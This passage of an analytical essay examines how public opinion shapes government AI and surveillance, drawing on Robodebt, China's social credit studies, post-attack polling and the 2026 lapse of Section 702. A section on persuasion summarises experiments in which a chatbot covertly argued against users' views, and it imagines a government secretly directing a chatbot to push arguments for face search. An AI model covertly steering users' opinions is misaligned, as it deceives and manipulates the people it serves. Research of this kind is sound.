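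People who received Robodebt letters opened them alone and often assumed the mistake was their own. Ministers presented the scheme as a way to catch people who had taken too much, and ending it meant giving up expected savings and repaying money already collected. The Dutch parents faced an even stronger presumption of guilt and kept losing to the government in court. In both countries, a few patient people with professional skills did most of the work of challenging the schemes. Most voters neither stopped the harm nor punished the governing parties at the next election, which is close to what the acquiescence view predicts.

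Three cases can't show which of the students' advantages mattered most, because the students had all of them at once. The elections also don't prove that voters didn't care, because the Dutch voted during a pandemic, when many approved of the prime minister's leadership, and Australians in 2019 were also choosing between tax policies.

These cases are also famous because somebody exposed them. The students could compare the algorithm's results with their teachers' opinions, and the Australians and the Dutch received letters demanding money. Many automated systems give the people they affect no such evidence. A family that software moves down a housing list, or a man it picks for extra police checks, may never learn that software was involved.

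Neither well-known scandals nor the list of 61 paused or cancelled systems can therefore show how often opposition succeeds. If a country had 50 harmful systems and abolished the only 5 that came to light, the public record would show that every known failure was reversed, even though the other 45 systems were still running.

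## How information and persuasion change opinion about AI in government

People can object only to what they know about, and governments control much of what the public learns about their software. Some governments now publish lists of their AI systems. Canada released its first government-wide AI register in November 2025, covering over 400 systems in more than 40 federal institutions. In April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70 per cent more than in the Biden administration's last list.

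A long list of government AI uses doesn't necessarily inform the public. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, found that the American list included plans to hand sensitive government functions to AI, but they still called the lack of transparency troubling. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examine what the Canadian register omits as well as what it reveals. Australia has required federal agencies since February 2025 to publish a statement on how they use AI, but many of these statements are hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). The researchers could not find a statement for 30 bodies that the policy may cover. Some of the statements they did find technically complied with the rules but told the public nothing useful.

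A disclosure can also be accurate but leave out the one fact people would object to. If the police in the city with two thousand cameras register their "video analysis software", a resident who reads the entry learns that the software exists, but not that an officer used it to identify everyone at a protest.

### Working for an algorithm and reading about AI

Margalit and Raviv, writing in the *British Journal of Political Science*, tested whether Americans change their views on AI in public policy after being managed by an algorithm or given information about AI. They ran the study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and began collecting data in February 2023. The political parties had not yet taken clear positions on AI, and only 15 per cent of participants were familiar with ChatGPT.

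In the first of three waves, workers answered a survey on social issues, including whether a predictive algorithm should replace a human in decisions such as where police patrol, who gets parole and who receives food stamps. The survey ended with an offer of more work, either cataloguing short texts for $1 or rating comments for $3. The offer described the $3 task as suited to competent people who could see the bigger picture, which gave workers a reason besides pay to want it.

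Three days later, workers who accepted the offer learned which task they had been assigned. The researchers had assigned tasks at random, but told some workers that an algorithm had decided and others that a named member of staff had, also at random. In fact, everyone did the same work. They read eight expert comments and rated how positive each one was. For one group, seven of the eight comments were optimistic about AI. For another, seven were pessimistic, and a third group read comments about fashion. Four to seven days after the task, the third wave asked again about AI in public policy. It appeared to come from a different employer so that workers would not connect it with the task, and 1,502 completed it.

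Being assigned a task by an algorithm rather than a human had no detectable effect on workers' policy views. The estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 points on a standardised index of support for algorithmic decisions, and none was distinguishable from zero. This held whether or not the algorithm gave workers the task they wanted. Yet 73 per cent of those assigned by the algorithm later remembered this, and as a group they were on average less satisfied and put less effort into the task than those assigned by a human. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally".

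Optimistic comments raised average support slightly, by 0.043 to 0.045 points on the index, but opinion on some policies moved much more. Compared with people who had read about fashion, those who had read optimistic comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and those who had read pessimistic comments were 8 points less likely. Neither kind of comment had much effect on views about parole or restraining orders, where support for AI was lowest to begin with.

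People also moved against their prior beliefs. Optimistic comments won over workers who had started out sceptical, and pessimistic comments lowered support among those who had started out favourable. Some arguments were more convincing than others. Among those who read the optimistic comments, 26 per cent found one about AI's accuracy the most convincing, while only 7 per cent chose one about human judges being swayed by emotion or tiredness.

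Workers who resented the software did not go on to oppose its use by the state, which is evidence against the idea that opposition will grow simply because more people deal with algorithms. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may struggle to connect a personal experience with a policy question, or may judge the policy by its effects on society. But losing a chance to earn $2 is a trivial harm, and the employer was not a government. Margalit and Raviv propose repeating the test with visas, permits and benefits. Dong and colleagues found that welfare claimants, who have experience of the system in question, were more reluctant than other people to let AI decide, although claimants also differ from other people in many other ways.

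The result on information is more encouraging. The effect lasted for days, whereas Wuttke and colleagues measured their larger effects within minutes. But nobody knows whether the information effect lasted for months, and the experiment did not vary who provided the information. The comments came from experts who had answered a Pew Research survey, and a Columbia Data Science Institute profile of Raviv describes the persuasive material as coming from trusted, nonpartisan sources. The same comments from a minister might have had less effect, or more among the minister's supporters.

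### When the government supplies the information

Governments as well as their critics can use the openness to persuasion that Margalit and Raviv found. Optimistic comments had a stronger effect than pessimistic ones, so an agency that publicises its software's accuracy and keeps quiet about its mistakes could win considerable support without saying anything false.

China has taken this much further with its social credit system, a set of local schemes that reward people and businesses officials judge trustworthy and punish those they don't. By 2018, 43 city governments had pilots, most of which shared records between agencies and made limited use of advanced algorithms. Blacklisted people could lose access to trains, good schools or government jobs, and at least 10 local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters. Yet in surveys, almost 80 per cent of Chinese citizens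 supported the system.

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, suspected that many supporters of the social credit system did not know it was used for repression. In 2019 they ran an experiment with 750 students at three universities. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, a second about it punishing someone who had criticised the government, and a third about both. A control group read neither.

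Learning about the repression lowered support by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points from an average of 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the drunk driver made no difference, perhaps because students had heard that side of the story many times. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a Stanford summary of the research, adds that the fall was larger among students who got their news only from state media. The researchers also read 646 state media reports on the system. Only 2.8 per cent were negative, and a single sentence in one of them mentioned possible political repression.

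Support was still roughly 6.6 out of 10 after the fall, so most of these students' approval did not depend on ignorance of the repression. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, found the same pattern among 2,133 Chinese internet users. They told some participants that the state had used health codes to stop people withdrawing their own money, and cameras to watch property owners defending their rights. Among those who were also told about mass monitoring, support was 0.12 points lower for street cameras and 0.27 points lower for phone tracking, on a four-point scale. The type of surveillance mattered more than what people had read about it. Average support was about 3.35 for street cameras, 2.7 for tracking a phone's location and 2.2 for analysing what people do on their phones.

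People can support a policy in a survey without acting on it, so it is useful to know whether information also affects what they do. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, ran an experiment while China was consulting the public on a law that would let police detain people for "harming national sentiments". Over 2,000 participants could write a comment, which the researchers then submitted anonymously to the government's website. Some first watched one-minute videos that had been circulating on Chinese TikTok.

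Without a video, 11.4 per cent of participants wrote a comment opposing the change. A critical video raised that share by 6.6 percentage points, and a nationalist video lowered it by 4.8 points. When people watched one of each, the effects cancelled out. Six months later Fisman and colleagues detected no effect, though few participants answered the follow-up. The nationalist videos may have worked partly by making critics feel outnumbered. In a second experiment, the researchers told viewers how earlier participants actually regarded critics of the law, and the emotional version of the video then had no more effect than the calm one.

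### What carries over to democracies

Levels of support in China don't carry over to democracies. *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (MERICS, 2020) found that 41 to 57 per cent of Chinese students approved of various social credit measures, compared with at most 19 per cent of German students. Chinese respondents may also hide their doubts, although Fisman and colleagues found little sign that fear of punishment affected their participants. A democratic government also cannot normally stop newspapers from reporting that it punished a critic.

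The mechanism is easier to apply to democracies. People approve of a system when they have heard only about its benefits, and approve less when they learn about a use that its promoters left out. This can happen with a single piece of software even where the press is free, because the agency and its supplier may be the only ones who know how officials use it. The public can't read about the protest searches, for example, until a journalist discovers them.

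How officials describe the use of a power also affects how people react to it. Pan, Xu and Xu found that when the Chinese state charges dissidents with ordinary crimes, people think less of the dissidents' morals, are less willing to protest on their behalf and are more supportive of punishing them. A democratic police force that describes its searches as a hunt for vandals might benefit in the same way, whether or not the description is fair. *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (Xu, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) found that critical framing lowered support only when the system monitored social behaviour, not when it monitored finances.

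Software is also less conspicuous than the officials it replaces. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, argues that both kinds of surveillance deter people from civic activity, but that digital surveillance does less damage to trust and to the regime's legitimacy because no human agent intrudes on private life. A survey experiment with over 500 Chinese students supported this. If it is also true in democracies, a government that replaces informers with software could discourage protest while losing less trust and legitimacy.

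### How persuasive AI has become

Governments have always been able to publicise their case, but with AI they can now argue it with each citizen individually. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about a quarter of an hour and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

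The strongest opponents AI faced were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a final experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a canvasser.

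AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, but accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were almost completely unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. If this holds for arguments about government, an agency's chatbot could defend a benefits system by citing the wrong error rate, and most users would not notice.

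Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be due to chance.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, with 19,145 participants, that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Knowing that the speaker is an AI may not make people harder to persuade. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI were persuaded more, because they saw little point in trying to persuade it and so argued back less. The experiments used everyday topics, such as whether to exercise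 in the morning or the evening.

AI may be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on housing, immigration and economic policy. The AI could make people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. A government facing objections might only need to create doubt, since people who are unsure of their complaint are probably less likely to pursue it.

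### Covert argument in everyday use

In all these experiments, researchers arranged persuasive conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

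Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, the members of one of these two groups each had a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues translated these shifts into votes on a hypothetical proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month. The covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, though that estimate could be due to chance. The open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

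The covert version failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing remarks were also evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues estimate that users who encountered the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, far less than after the open conversation.

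Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This fits the findings of Tadepalli (2026), who looked for signs of large-scale AI persuasion in the real world in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest.

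### Hidden and open persuasion by a state

Suppose a government quietly asked a chatbot company to include arguments for face search whenever users mentioned crime. The evidence from basic income suggests this would change few minds, and outsiders could detect it by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing the answers. But a shift of one percentage point could decide a close referendum, and retraining the model to be more persuasive might change more minds than only changing its instructions.

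An open campaign could be much more powerful, but people have to agree to listen, and few will choose to spend fifteen minutes discussing surveillance cameras with a police chatbot. People who already have a problem with an agency are more likely to start the conversation themselves. A woman whose housing benefit has stopped, for example, will contact the benefits office, and its chatbot could explain at length why the decision was reasonable. She is also one of the few people with grounds to appeal, and even if the chatbot's influence faded within months, she might have missed the deadline by then.

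This danger is speculative, because neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested a government defending its own powers. People might discount arguments from an agency with an obvious interest in the outcome. Greubel and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since participants in their experiment were just as easily swayed when they knew the chatbot belonged to a bank that would profit from the sale. Citizens might also defer to an official source. On the other hand, they might be harder to persuade about a benefit they need than about a policy they have barely considered.

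Critics can use persuasive AI too. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. In the Chinese experiment, a critical video cancelled out a nationalist one. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could decide which positions their models can be used to promote. A campaign against face search that used these models would then depend on a company that might also be selling software to the police.

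Another drawback of open persuasion for a government is that it draws attention to the system. A police force that defends its face searches has to tell residents about them. Secrecy avoids this and requires no skill at persuasion, but it can fail badly if a journalist or an official reveals the truth. When students in the experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao learned what the system could do, support fell most among those who had relied on state media.

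## Whether crises make people accept surveillance, and for how long

After a bombing or during an epidemic, frightened people may welcome phone tracking they would normally object to, and governments have often introduced new powers at such moments. How this affects the balance of power depends on how far acceptance rises after a shock and whether it falls again. Suppose support for letting the police use facial recognition to search street cameras jumps from 45 to 70 per cent after a bombing. If support is back at 45 per cent two years later, the government has had a brief chance to introduce something most people don't want in normal times. If it stays at 70 per cent, a government that keeps the searches is doing what voters want.

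### American opinion after September 2001

Corning and Singer (2008), in *Public Opinion Data on U.S. Attitudes Toward Government Counterterrorism Efforts*, reviewed more than 100 surveys for the US National Research Council. The most useful series came from the polling firm Harris, which asked about a list of police powers a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and repeated many of the questions seven times by July 2006. Harris told people that the police might use these powers against terrorist suspects, and reminded them that the powers "would also affect our civil liberties". The table shows the percentage in favour at four of the eight dates.

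| Power | Sept 2001 | Feb 2004 | June 2005 | July 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions | 81 | 64 | 62 | 61 |
| More cameras on streets and in public places | 63 | 61 | 59 | 70 |
| Police monitoring of internet chat rooms | 63 | 50 | 57 | 62 |
| More monitoring of mobile phones and e-mail | 54 | 36 | 37 | 52 |

Corning and Singer conclude that tolerance for most measures declined in the five years after the attacks, but this fits the first four years better than the fifth. Support for monitoring phones and e-mail had fallen by 17 points by June 2005, then recovered almost completely within 13 months. They think the London Underground bombings of July 2005 probably caused this recovery, and that cameras gained support because footage had helped to identify the bombers. If they are right, an attack in another country reversed most of a four-year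 decline.

In September 2001, 86 per cent of Americans told Harris they favoured using facial recognition to look for suspected terrorists at public events and other places. Support never fell below 77 per cent in Harris's later polls, and it was 80 per cent in the last one.

People's tolerance depended heavily on whose privacy was at stake. In the same month that 54 per cent told Harris they favoured more monitoring of phones and e-mail, only 26 per cent told the Pew Research Center that the government should be allowed to monitor "your personal telephone calls and e-mails". Pew later tested this wording by dropping "your" for half of its respondents. Support was 33 per cent without the word and 22 per cent with it in August 2002, and 34 and 22 per cent in December 2006. Much of the apparent support for surveillance after the attacks was therefore support for monitoring other people. *Security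 vs. civil liberties* (2023) found a similar pattern in a 2022 German survey experiment, in which people preferred surveillance aimed at suspects to surveillance of everyone.

The Harris series began after the attacks, so it can't show whether opinion returned to its earlier level. But a pollster had asked another question in May 2001, four months before the attacks. At that time, 33 per cent of registered voters were willing to give up some personal freedom to reduce the threat of terrorism. After the attacks the figure was 71 per cent. It fell to 61 per cent within a year and to 54 per cent by May 2006, so 21 points of the 38-point rise remained after almost five years.

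Some of this decline may have been a reaction to disclosures about surveillance rather than a result of fading fear. In December 2005 the government confirmed that it had been monitoring communications without warrants, and in May 2006 Americans learned that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was collecting the phone records of millions of them. Willingness to give up freedom dropped in the surveys that followed each disclosure. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who opposed anti-terrorism measures that would violate their basic civil liberties rose from about half in January 2002 to 65 per cent in December 2005, just after the first disclosure.

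People could hold that view and still accept a particular programme. In the month the phone records story broke, four pollsters asked about the database and found between 43 and 63 per cent in favour. The pollster that found the highest approval mentioned terrorism twice and told respondents that nobody was listening to the calls, while the one that found the lowest emphasised the billions of numbers and the three phone companies that had supplied them.

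These polls may also have somewhat overstated acceptance throughout. A study cited in the review put the average response rate for national media surveys at 22 per cent, and Corning and Singer suspect that the people most worried about privacy were the most likely to refuse. Such a bias would not by itself explain why acceptance rose and fell.

### Week by week after the London bombings

The London bombings allow a closer before-and-after comparison than polls taken months apart, because they happened during the annual British Social Attitudes Survey. Four men killed 52 people on 7 July 2005, and the survey's interviews ran from 31 May to 24 November. That year's survey happened to include questions about counter-terrorism powers.

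The survey had drawn its households at random from a list of addresses, so whether a person answered before or after the attack was largely a matter of chance. Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021), in *Wait and see?*, used this to estimate the effect of the attack with an equation that amounts to

support for restrictions = α + β × (interview after the attack) + γ × (personal characteristics) + error

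Here α is a constant and β is the difference in answers between people surveyed before the attack and otherwise similar people surveyed after it. The personal characteristics include age, sex, education, income, region and whether someone had voted Labour, the governing party. Epifanio and colleagues estimated β separately for the first week after the attack, the rest of the first month, and the period from 7 August to the end of the survey. They did this for two indices, one covering privacy and expression (compulsory identity cards, tapping phones and e-mail, banning protests and banning some speech) and the other covering the rights of suspects, such as protection from torture and arbitrary detention.

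In the first week after the attack, support for restricting privacy was not distinguishably higher than before. Over the rest of the month it rose by 0.59 points, or about 19 per cent of the pre-attack average of 3.13 on an index shifted to start at zero. From August to November it was still about 20 per cent above that average. Support for restricting suspects' rights rose by 21 per cent in the first month and was 14 per cent above its pre-attack level from August to November. These percentages are changes in average index scores, not in the share of people who favoured restrictions. Epifanio and colleagues put the effect at about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move the average respondent from mild opposition to mild support.

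People who answered in the first week after the attack already thought another attack much more likely than earlier respondents had, and they worried more about terrorism. They were also more inclined to see human rights law as an obstacle to military action. Numbness therefore does not explain why support for restrictions changed little that week. Several of these emotional reactions faded over the following weeks, while support for restrictions grew and then held. One would expect the opposite if fear made people demand tougher laws.

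Epifanio and colleagues argue that people waited for cues from the media. Newspapers mostly described the attack in the first week and later turned to what the government should do about it. The prime minister, Tony Blair, seems to have had less influence. His speech of 5 August announcing twelve counter-terrorism measures had no detectable effect, except that Conservative voters became more willing to restrict freedoms. The media explanation is plausible, but it rests on trends in coverage and opinion that coincided.

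The first-week result is also less firm than the title *Wait and see?* implies. It comes from an analysis of about 240 people, and the estimate for privacy was 0.24 with a standard error of 0.18. The 95 per cent range runs from about −0.11 to 0.59, and its upper end is about the size of the later effect. Answers to all eight separate questions leaned towards more restriction, most strongly on phone and e-mail tapping. The attack may well have had a modest immediate effect that the sample was too small to detect. The evidence for a larger rise in the following weeks is much stronger.

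If much of the shift comes later, then for a short period after an attack many people have not yet decided what they want. Newspapers, opposition politicians and civil liberties groups could influence the outcome in those days, and so could a minister with a bill already drafted.

Norris (2017), in *Authoritarianism and privacy*, used the same British survey to examine who had changed their minds. People with strongly authoritarian attitudes, who value obedience and conformity, gave much the same answers about privacy before and after the bombings. Everyone else's answers shifted, which is how a minority's view can become the majority's during a threat. The analysis included only 227 people. Its result also doesn't fit neatly with the finding by Epifanio and colleagues that less educated people shifted while university graduates did not, since less educated people tend to score higher on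 authoritarianism.

The survey ended four and a half months after the bombings, so it would have missed any slower drop. Together with the American polls, it suggests acceptance builds over a few weeks, lasts for months, and then declines over years unless another attack renews it.

### Fear during the pandemic

Opinion moved faster in the first weeks of COVID-19. On 16 and 17 March 2020, 66 per cent of French respondents opposed using mobile phones to trace infected people. Opposition fell to 46 per cent a week later and to 38 per cent three weeks after that. Vasilopoulos, McAvay and colleagues questioned the same people repeatedly for *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, so a change in who answered can't explain the drop. Support may not have risen by as much, because some people may only have become unsure.

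The kind of threat may help explain the contrast with London. A virus could infect almost anyone, and people who gave up their data to phone tracking could expect some protection in return. Londoners had reason to be afraid after the bombings, but it was less obvious which new power would have kept them safe.

Vasilopoulos and colleagues studied support for phone surveillance and army-enforced curfews in France, Italy, Austria, Germany and Britain between March and December 2020. People who trusted their government were more likely to come to accept both measures, as one would expect, since they could assume ministers meant well and would later restore their freedoms. But trust made no difference among fearful people, and those who strongly distrusted the government were as likely to accept phone surveillance as those who trusted it most.

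This is a serious problem for the resistance view, which relies on distrust to make people object. People who believe that ministers abuse their powers should be the first to refuse them new ones, but in this crisis fear was enough to override that belief. The researchers could not assign fear at random, so another trait of fearful people might explain part of the result, but following the same individuals over time makes this less likely. Majority support for emergency surveillance can also hide reluctance among disadvantaged groups, which Alsan and colleagues found were less willing to give up rights during the pandemic.

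The French figures show that opposition can collapse quickly, but not how quickly it returns. The five-country research stopped in December 2020, when the pandemic was still at its height in much of Europe. The American evidence better shows what happens when a danger recedes, though it concerns a different kind of danger.

### Why powers can outlast the fear

Nineteen years after the September 2001 attacks, YouGov (2020) asked 1,500 Americans to choose between civil liberties and protection from terrorism, and 63 per cent put civil liberties first. Only 7 per cent thought a major attack in the coming year was very likely. Yet 49 per cent said the security, surveillance and military action that followed the attacks had been worth it, and 23 per cent said it had not. Because the question combined wars abroad with surveillance at home, it doesn't precisely measure opinion on either. Still,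 many people evidently preferred liberty in principle but did not want to undo what the government had done.

Acceptance may last partly because people become more supportive of harsh measures once these are in place, according to research by the sociologists Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza that Epifanio and colleagues cite. Support may eventually fall as younger generations replace older ones. Among Americans aged 18 to 30, who were small children or not yet born in 2001, 35 per cent thought the response to that year's attacks had been worth it and 35 per cent thought it had not.

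A surveillance power can outlast the rise in public support that created it, because a return to earlier levels of support would not by itself repeal the law. Suppose 40 per cent of voters favour phone surveillance in normal times, an attack raises this to 65 per cent, and parliament passes a surveillance law that month. Three years later support is back at 40 per cent, but the law remains in force. Repealing it takes a new majority in parliament, and opponents have to win that majority when few people are thinking about surveillance and most members have other priorities.

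Money and organisation add to the advantage. By then an agency has hired staff and signed contracts, and it can point to cases the new power helped to solve. Its critics have to argue about harms that are often secret. The data may also become more useful as software improves. A city might install two thousand cameras after a bombing, when officers have to watch the recordings themselves. It could later use facial recognition to search any footage it has kept, without seeking approval for new cameras.

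Emergency powers need not become permanent. Corning and Singer, drawing on the privacy scholar Alan Westin, observe that before 2001 the United States had normally rescinded such powers when the emergency receded. Legislators can also write an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, into a law. Those who want to keep the power must then win a majority again each time it is due to end.

### American surveillance law, 2001 to 2026

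The United States has given up some of the surveillance powers it adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within weeks of the attacks. In 2015 it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, two years after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the legal basis for it. In March 2020 it let three other powers lapse. One was the expanded authority to demand business records, which had been the legal basis for the bulk collection.

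Another power, warrantless monitoring, has lasted longer. It began in secret after the September 11 attacks, and the government confirmed it in 2005. Congress gave such surveillance a temporary legal basis in 2007 and a more durable one in 2008, in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how Section 702 works. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. A special court reviews the rules and can approve them for up to a year. The agencies may then order American communications companies to help them monitor any foreigner abroad who fits the rules, without asking the court about each one.

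Under Section 702, the agencies are not supposed to target Americans, but they do collect messages between Americans and the people they target. *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026) puts the number of targets at about 350,000 and says that strict rules govern what officials may do with Americans' information. Critics want officials to get a warrant before searching the collected messages for a particular American. The government's main argument for Section 702 is that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

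Section 702 has always had a sunset clause, but for nearly two decades Congress renewed the law each time, and the clause led mainly to changes in detail. In 2024, 71 per cent of House Democrats voted for the last full renewal, which included more than 50 reforms. Supporters could reasonably say that the expiry dates had produced regular oversight, while opponents could reply that the central power had survived every review.

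The routine broke down in 2026, when Section 702 expired on 12 June, its first lapse since 2008. Congress had extended the April deadline by ten days and then by another 45, with the House approving the second extension by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). The House also passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. After President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official and loyal ally, to lead the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, Democratic support for renewal collapsed, and a last short extension failed with opposition from both parties.

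The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) blames the missed deadline on the row over the appointment. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, from a privacy group, instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms that senators from both parties had proposed. Both explanations concern politicians, and neither involves voters forcing Congress to act.

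Public opinion nevertheless favoured the reformers, at least according to a March 2026 poll of 1,251 likely voters, conducted by Data for Progress (2026) and published by the campaign group Demand Progress. In the poll, 12 per cent wanted Congress to renew the law unchanged, 37 per cent wanted no renewal, and another 37 per cent wanted renewal only with restrictions on buying personal data. These results deserve some caution because the poll was a campaign group's own and the law is technical. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel who favours the power, said during an earlier renewal debate that some of it "isn't easily understood by the public", as SecurityWeek reported. If he is right, many of those voters were expressing a general attitude to spying more than a view of this law.

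The lapse did not stop the surveillance. The court had approved a new set of rules in March 2026, and the law lets existing orders run until they expire. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, and companies must keep complying until then. Gerstell told Michigan Public (2026) that it would be wrong to call the lapse "a horrific risk", but he thought it irresponsible to accept a risk that Congress could have avoided.

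Six days before the law expired, two leading Republican senators had asked the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Unless a new law or such an order replaces the old law, the government will generally have to apply to the court for each target after March and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one.

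Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improved the prospects for reforming Section 702, so its supporters in both parties want to renew it before the new members arrive in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a Republican senator's plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Jim Himes, the Democrat in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act early because he expects "a very different 702" if the decision waits until 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, opposes any renewal without major reforms and has never felt so close to winning them. Congress had not settled the matter by 20 November.

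This history supports the idea that surveillance powers outlast the fear that produced them, though a sunset clause can help end them. A practice that began in secret after an attack was still running 25 years later, long after most Americans had stopped expecting another attack. But Section 702 did expire, and without a sunset clause the quarrel over Pulte would not have affected it. The clause set a date on which the law would end if Congress did nothing, an advantage that public opinion alone had not given opponents. It also gave Himes and his allies a reason to hurry, since they could foresee that a new Congress would be less favourable.

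### Attitudes to liberty and security in 2026

YouGov began its survey *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) of 1,003 American adults three days after Section 702 expired. Fifty-nine per cent called collecting and analysing Americans' phone and internet data an unnecessary intrusion, while 20 per cent called it a justified way to fight terrorism and crime. Forty-eight per cent thought the government went too far in collecting such data, and 8 per cent thought it did not go far enough.

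Opinion was much closer when people were asked whether they would give up more privacy if it led to less crime and terrorism. In response, 34 per cent said they would, 38 per cent said they wouldn't, and 28 per cent were not sure. An attack that persuaded most of the unsure group would produce a majority for more surveillance, even if nobody who had said no changed their mind.

People still distinguished sharply between suspects and everyone else. Three-quarters thought it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, while 34 per cent thought so for people who attend protests and 24 per cent for US citizens in general. Seventy-two per cent were at least somewhat concerned that the government could use its surveillance powers against political opponents or to suppress dissent.

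Facial recognition no longer has the overwhelming support that Harris found in 2001, although the questions are too different for a direct comparison. More people supported banning its use by law enforcement (43 per cent) than opposed a ban (35 per cent). But when YouGov asked about tracking a citizen's face in public, most people accepted it in some circumstances. Fifty-two per cent thought it acceptable if the person was under investigation for a crime, 9 per cent thought it always acceptable and 26 per cent never. A larger majority, 81 per cent, supported requiring transparency about when and how the government uses AI to make decisions.

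None of these studies measured opinion during a crisis in which mature AI surveillance was the proposed remedy. Facial recognition was crude when Harris asked about it in 2001, and the phone tracking of 2020 was meant to find people who might have caught COVID-19. After a future bombing, a government could offer to search footage from every public camera in the country for the suspects within minutes, and it might be able to show that the search had worked.

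Judging by the past, such an offer would be popular. Support for cameras rose after footage helped to identify the London bombers, and support for facial recognition barely declined in the years after 2001. People also prefer surveillance of suspects to surveillance of everyone, but a face search combines the two, because the software scans every passer-by to find one person. A minister could truthfully call it a search for terrorists, and an opponent a scan of your face. In Pew's experiments on phone calls and e-mails, the word "your" alone lowered support by 11 or 12 points.

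## Whether opposition to surveillance changes what governments do

In 2025 and 2026, residents of hundreds of American towns asked their local governments to remove cameras that read number plates, and many governments agreed. Most of the cameras came from Flock Safety, which sells them to police forces, businesses and neighbourhood groups. The campaign is a useful test of whether objections to surveillance change decisions, because so many places faced the same choice about the same product and made different decisions.

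### What the cameras record

Flock cameras photograph passing cars from the roadside. AI software reads each plate and picks out details such as the car's make, model and colour. The system stores these with the time and place, so an officer can look up a car's past movements or get an alert the next time it passes a camera. According to *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026), the network in League City, a Houston suburb of about 120,000 residents, had 55 cameras. Local police used it about 200 times a month, and more than 400 agencies had access to the records.

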